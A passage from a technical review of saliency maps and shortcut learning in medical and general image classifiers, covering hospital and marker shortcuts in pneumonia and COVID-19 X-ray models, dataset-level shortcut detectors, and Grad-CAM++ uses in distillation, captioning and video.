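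Zech and colleagues trained a second network to recognise which hospital an image came from. It was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Its activation maps, made with a variant of CAM, were especially bright in the corners of the image, where technicians place a metal token that marks the patient's left or right side. Many other parts of the image also held clues. In a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 35.7 of the map's 49 cells were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty, though some of those cells may have picked up the token from outside their own square.

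These maps explain the network that names hospitals, so they can't show that the pneumonia classifier used the token, or even the hospital. Zech and colleagues tested the second of these by changing the training data. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source, with pneumonia in 5% of the patients overall but divided differently between the sources:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new images from the same sources | AUC on images from Indiana |
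|---|---|---|
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly an image's hospital predicted pneumonia in the training data, the better the classifier did on images from the training hospitals and the worse it did on images from Indiana. When the training hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, it did about equally well on both. The Indiana figures are uncertain because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia, but the pattern was the same whichever training hospital had the higher rate.

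This experiment is convincing evidence that the pneumonia classifiers used the hospital an image came from as a shortcut, and it did not need a map. It does not show which features identified the hospital. Zech and colleagues recommend testing a classifier on images from a varied group of outside hospitals before anyone relies on it.

### COVID-19 classifiers

The training data for the first COVID-19 classifiers made such a shortcut almost unavoidable. Developers often took all the images of infected patients from one collection and all the others from another, so anything that distinguished the collections also predicted the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a classifier of this kind using 408 positive X-rays, mostly taken from figures in publications, and 112,120 negative ones from NIH. The classifier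 lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain. Simpler networks and stricter labels didn't close the gap, which makes it less likely that network complexity or loose labels caused it.

For their maps, they used Expected Gradients, an extension of integrated gradients. The value of pixel $i$ is

$$\phi_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

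where $x'$ is a reference image and $\alpha$ a random point on the way from $x'$ to the image $x$. The references were COVID-negative X-rays from the training data instead of a single blank image. The map therefore explains why the output for this patient differs from the average output for negative ones.

The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, where doctors look for the disease. They also highlighted the left and right markers, arrows drawn on the published figures, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. DeGrave and colleagues followed up two of these observations with experiments.

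First, they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. This multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the negative image and divided them by about 280 for the positive image. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's output as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's output more.

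The second experiment concerned the shoulders, which sit nearer the top of the picture in the positive collection. Moving a negative patient's shoulders into the top corners multiplied the predicted odds by about 700, and again only four of 1,000 random patches had a larger effect. The map marked the shoulders only after the move, so the classifier was probably responding to their position, which a map of the original image alone would not have suggested.

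The random patches serve as a control, because cutting any part of an X-ray might change the output. The copyright tag test didn't need them because the neural network served as the control.

DeGrave and colleagues also trained a pair of generators to turn negative X-rays into positive-looking ones and vice versa. The generators changed the lungs, as a doctor would expect, but they also often added or removed markers and altered the brightness at the edges. These changes reveal differences between the collections that a map of a single image might miss, but they don't show by themselves which differences the classifiers use. The classifiers usually assigned the altered images to the new class, though, so the changes must have included most of what they respond to.

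DeGrave and colleagues also found that networks can recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays passed through the chest from front to back or back to front, about as well in new hospitals as in familiar ones. Testing on outside hospitals therefore won't expose a classifier that relies on such a feature if the feature correlates with the disease in both places. They conclude that only a minority of their classifiers' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. They inferred this from several results rather than measuring it directly, but the marker and shoulder experiments make it plausible.

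### Shortcuts that have no place

These tests were possible because the tag, the markers and the shoulders each occupied a small area away from the organ or animal in question. The map could highlight each one, and the researchers could remove or move it. A map cannot single out a shortcut that is spread over the whole image.

Zech and colleagues found a possible shortcut in X-rays from Mount Sinai. A network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a classifier could use the department to help predict it. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours, so that air appeared white instead of black. The images also carried distinctive text. The researchers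 discovered these differences only when they looked through the X-rays. A saliency map might well have marked the text, but it could hardly have shown the inversion, which affects the whole image. The blurred backgrounds that users failed to identify in the planted-shortcut experiments pose a similar problem.

A map can look right even when the classifier relies on such a shortcut. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays* reports that classifiers still learned to recognise an image's source after the researchers had cropped the images to the lungs. Any map of such a classifier has to fall on the lungs, because the image shows nothing else. A radiologist would probably find that map reassuring, yet the classifier may be responding to features specific to a particular X-ray machine. The lesion-marking maps in the breast MRI study carried a similar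 risk.

In an extreme example with an ordinary photograph, Selvaraju and colleagues added faint noise to a picture of a dog and a cat until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 99.99%. The probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, fell to about $10^{-20}$, but the Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still marked the dog. They present this as a sign that Grad-CAM is robust to adversarial noise. It is equally a sign that a well-placed map can reveal little about the decision, because the map of the dog did not show that the network had misclassified the image.

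A researcher who thinks to test for this kind of shortcut can still expose it by inverting the colours, sharpening the image or changing its contrast, then checking whether the output changes. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* instead tests the dataset, using "detective" networks that each respond to one kind of shortcut, such as sharpness. If a detective can separate the COVID-positive X-rays in a dataset from the negative ones, with an AUC clearly different from 0.5, the dataset contains that shortcut. The networks detected differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets compiled by medical professionals.

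This shows that a shortcut is available, but not whether a given classifier uses it. Knowing that it is available may be enough for someone about to train a classifier. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes software, AutoQC, that also checks images before training. It standardises large collections of X-rays, summarises them and suggests which images a person should review. Both methods depend on a list of things to look for, whereas a map can draw attention to something nobody had thought of, as it did with the tag.

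### Maps as a training signal

A map can also serve to train another network. Chattopadhyay and colleagues used Grad-CAM++ in distillation, in which a small "student" network learns from a larger "teacher". They added a term to the student's usual loss that penalises differences between the two networks' maps for the correct class:

$$L = L_{\text{labels}} + \alpha\, \lVert L^c_{\text{student}} - L^c_{\text{teacher}} \rVert_2^2$$

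On CIFAR-10, the student had 0.7 million parameters and the teacher 2.2 million. The teacher's error was 5.8%. The student's errors, in per cent, were:

| Trained on | Without the teacher's output probabilities | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 6.78 | 5.68 |
| Labels and Grad-CAM++ maps | 6.74 | 5.56 |
| Labels and Grad-CAM maps | 6.86 | 5.80 |

CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so the improvement from 6.78% to 6.74% means four more images classified correctly. Retraining the same network from a different random start could easily change the result by more than that, and the paper gives only one error rate for each setting. The teacher's output probabilities helped far more than its maps did.

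The gain was much larger on PASCAL VOC 2007, where the student's mean average precision rose from 0.31 with labels alone to 0.42 with Grad-CAM++ maps, compared with 0.34 for ordinary distillation. Chattopadhyay and colleagues suggest that maps can be more informative for larger images. But the teacher had trained on ImageNet and the student only on the VOC images, so the maps may have helped mainly by showing the student where the objects were. Hand-drawn boxes might have done the same. Without a comparison with such boxes or with Grad-CAM maps, the result shows that the maps contain useful information about location, but not that they explain the teacher's decisions.

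### Captions, video and real-time masks

Chattopadhyay and colleagues also applied Grad-CAM++ to a network that writes captions, using the logarithm of the caption's probability in place of a class score. For "A young girl accompanied by a small plant", Grad-CAM++ marked the girl and the plant, while Grad-CAM marked only the girl. For captions, they give only examples like this one as evidence.

The Grad-CAM++ paper also tested the maps on 3,000 video clips, using a network that classifies 16-frame clips by sport. Average Drop was 59.79% for Grad-CAM++ and 95.26% for Grad-CAM, a far wider gap than for photographs. Much of the gap may come from brightness, because the score favours bright maps and a 95% loss of confidence means that Grad-CAM's maps left the network almost nothing to recognise.

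One of the clips shows that a good score can leave open whether a network relies on a shortcut. The network had identified a one-day international, a type of cricket match, and the Grad-CAM++ map marked mainly the scoreboard, with less weight on the players and the pitch. Chattopadhyay and colleagues count this in the method's favour because they consider the map more meaningful than Grad-CAM's faint one. But the network may have used the scoreboard as a shortcut for recognising cricket, just as the copyright tag was a shortcut for recognising horses. Blanking out the scoreboard in this clip, and adding it to a clip of another sport, would have shown whether it did.

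Dabkowski and Gal proposed their masking model for live video but tested it only on still images. An engineer watching a live mask could notice something odd, but would still have to stop and edit the frames to test the suspicion. Speed would be more useful for a survey like SpRAy. At 100 images a second, a masking model could produce masks for all 9,963 images in PASCAL VOC 2007 in under two minutes, and the masks could then be sorted into groups.

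It is less certain whether those masks would reveal a shortcut. Dabkowski and Gal say that any biases of the masking model don't seem to affect how well it finds biases in other classifiers, but they base this on localisation error and the crop score, neither of which involves a classifier with a known bias. The copyright tag would be a hard test, because it appeared in only a fifth of the horse pictures and a masking model could miss it with little increase in its training loss.
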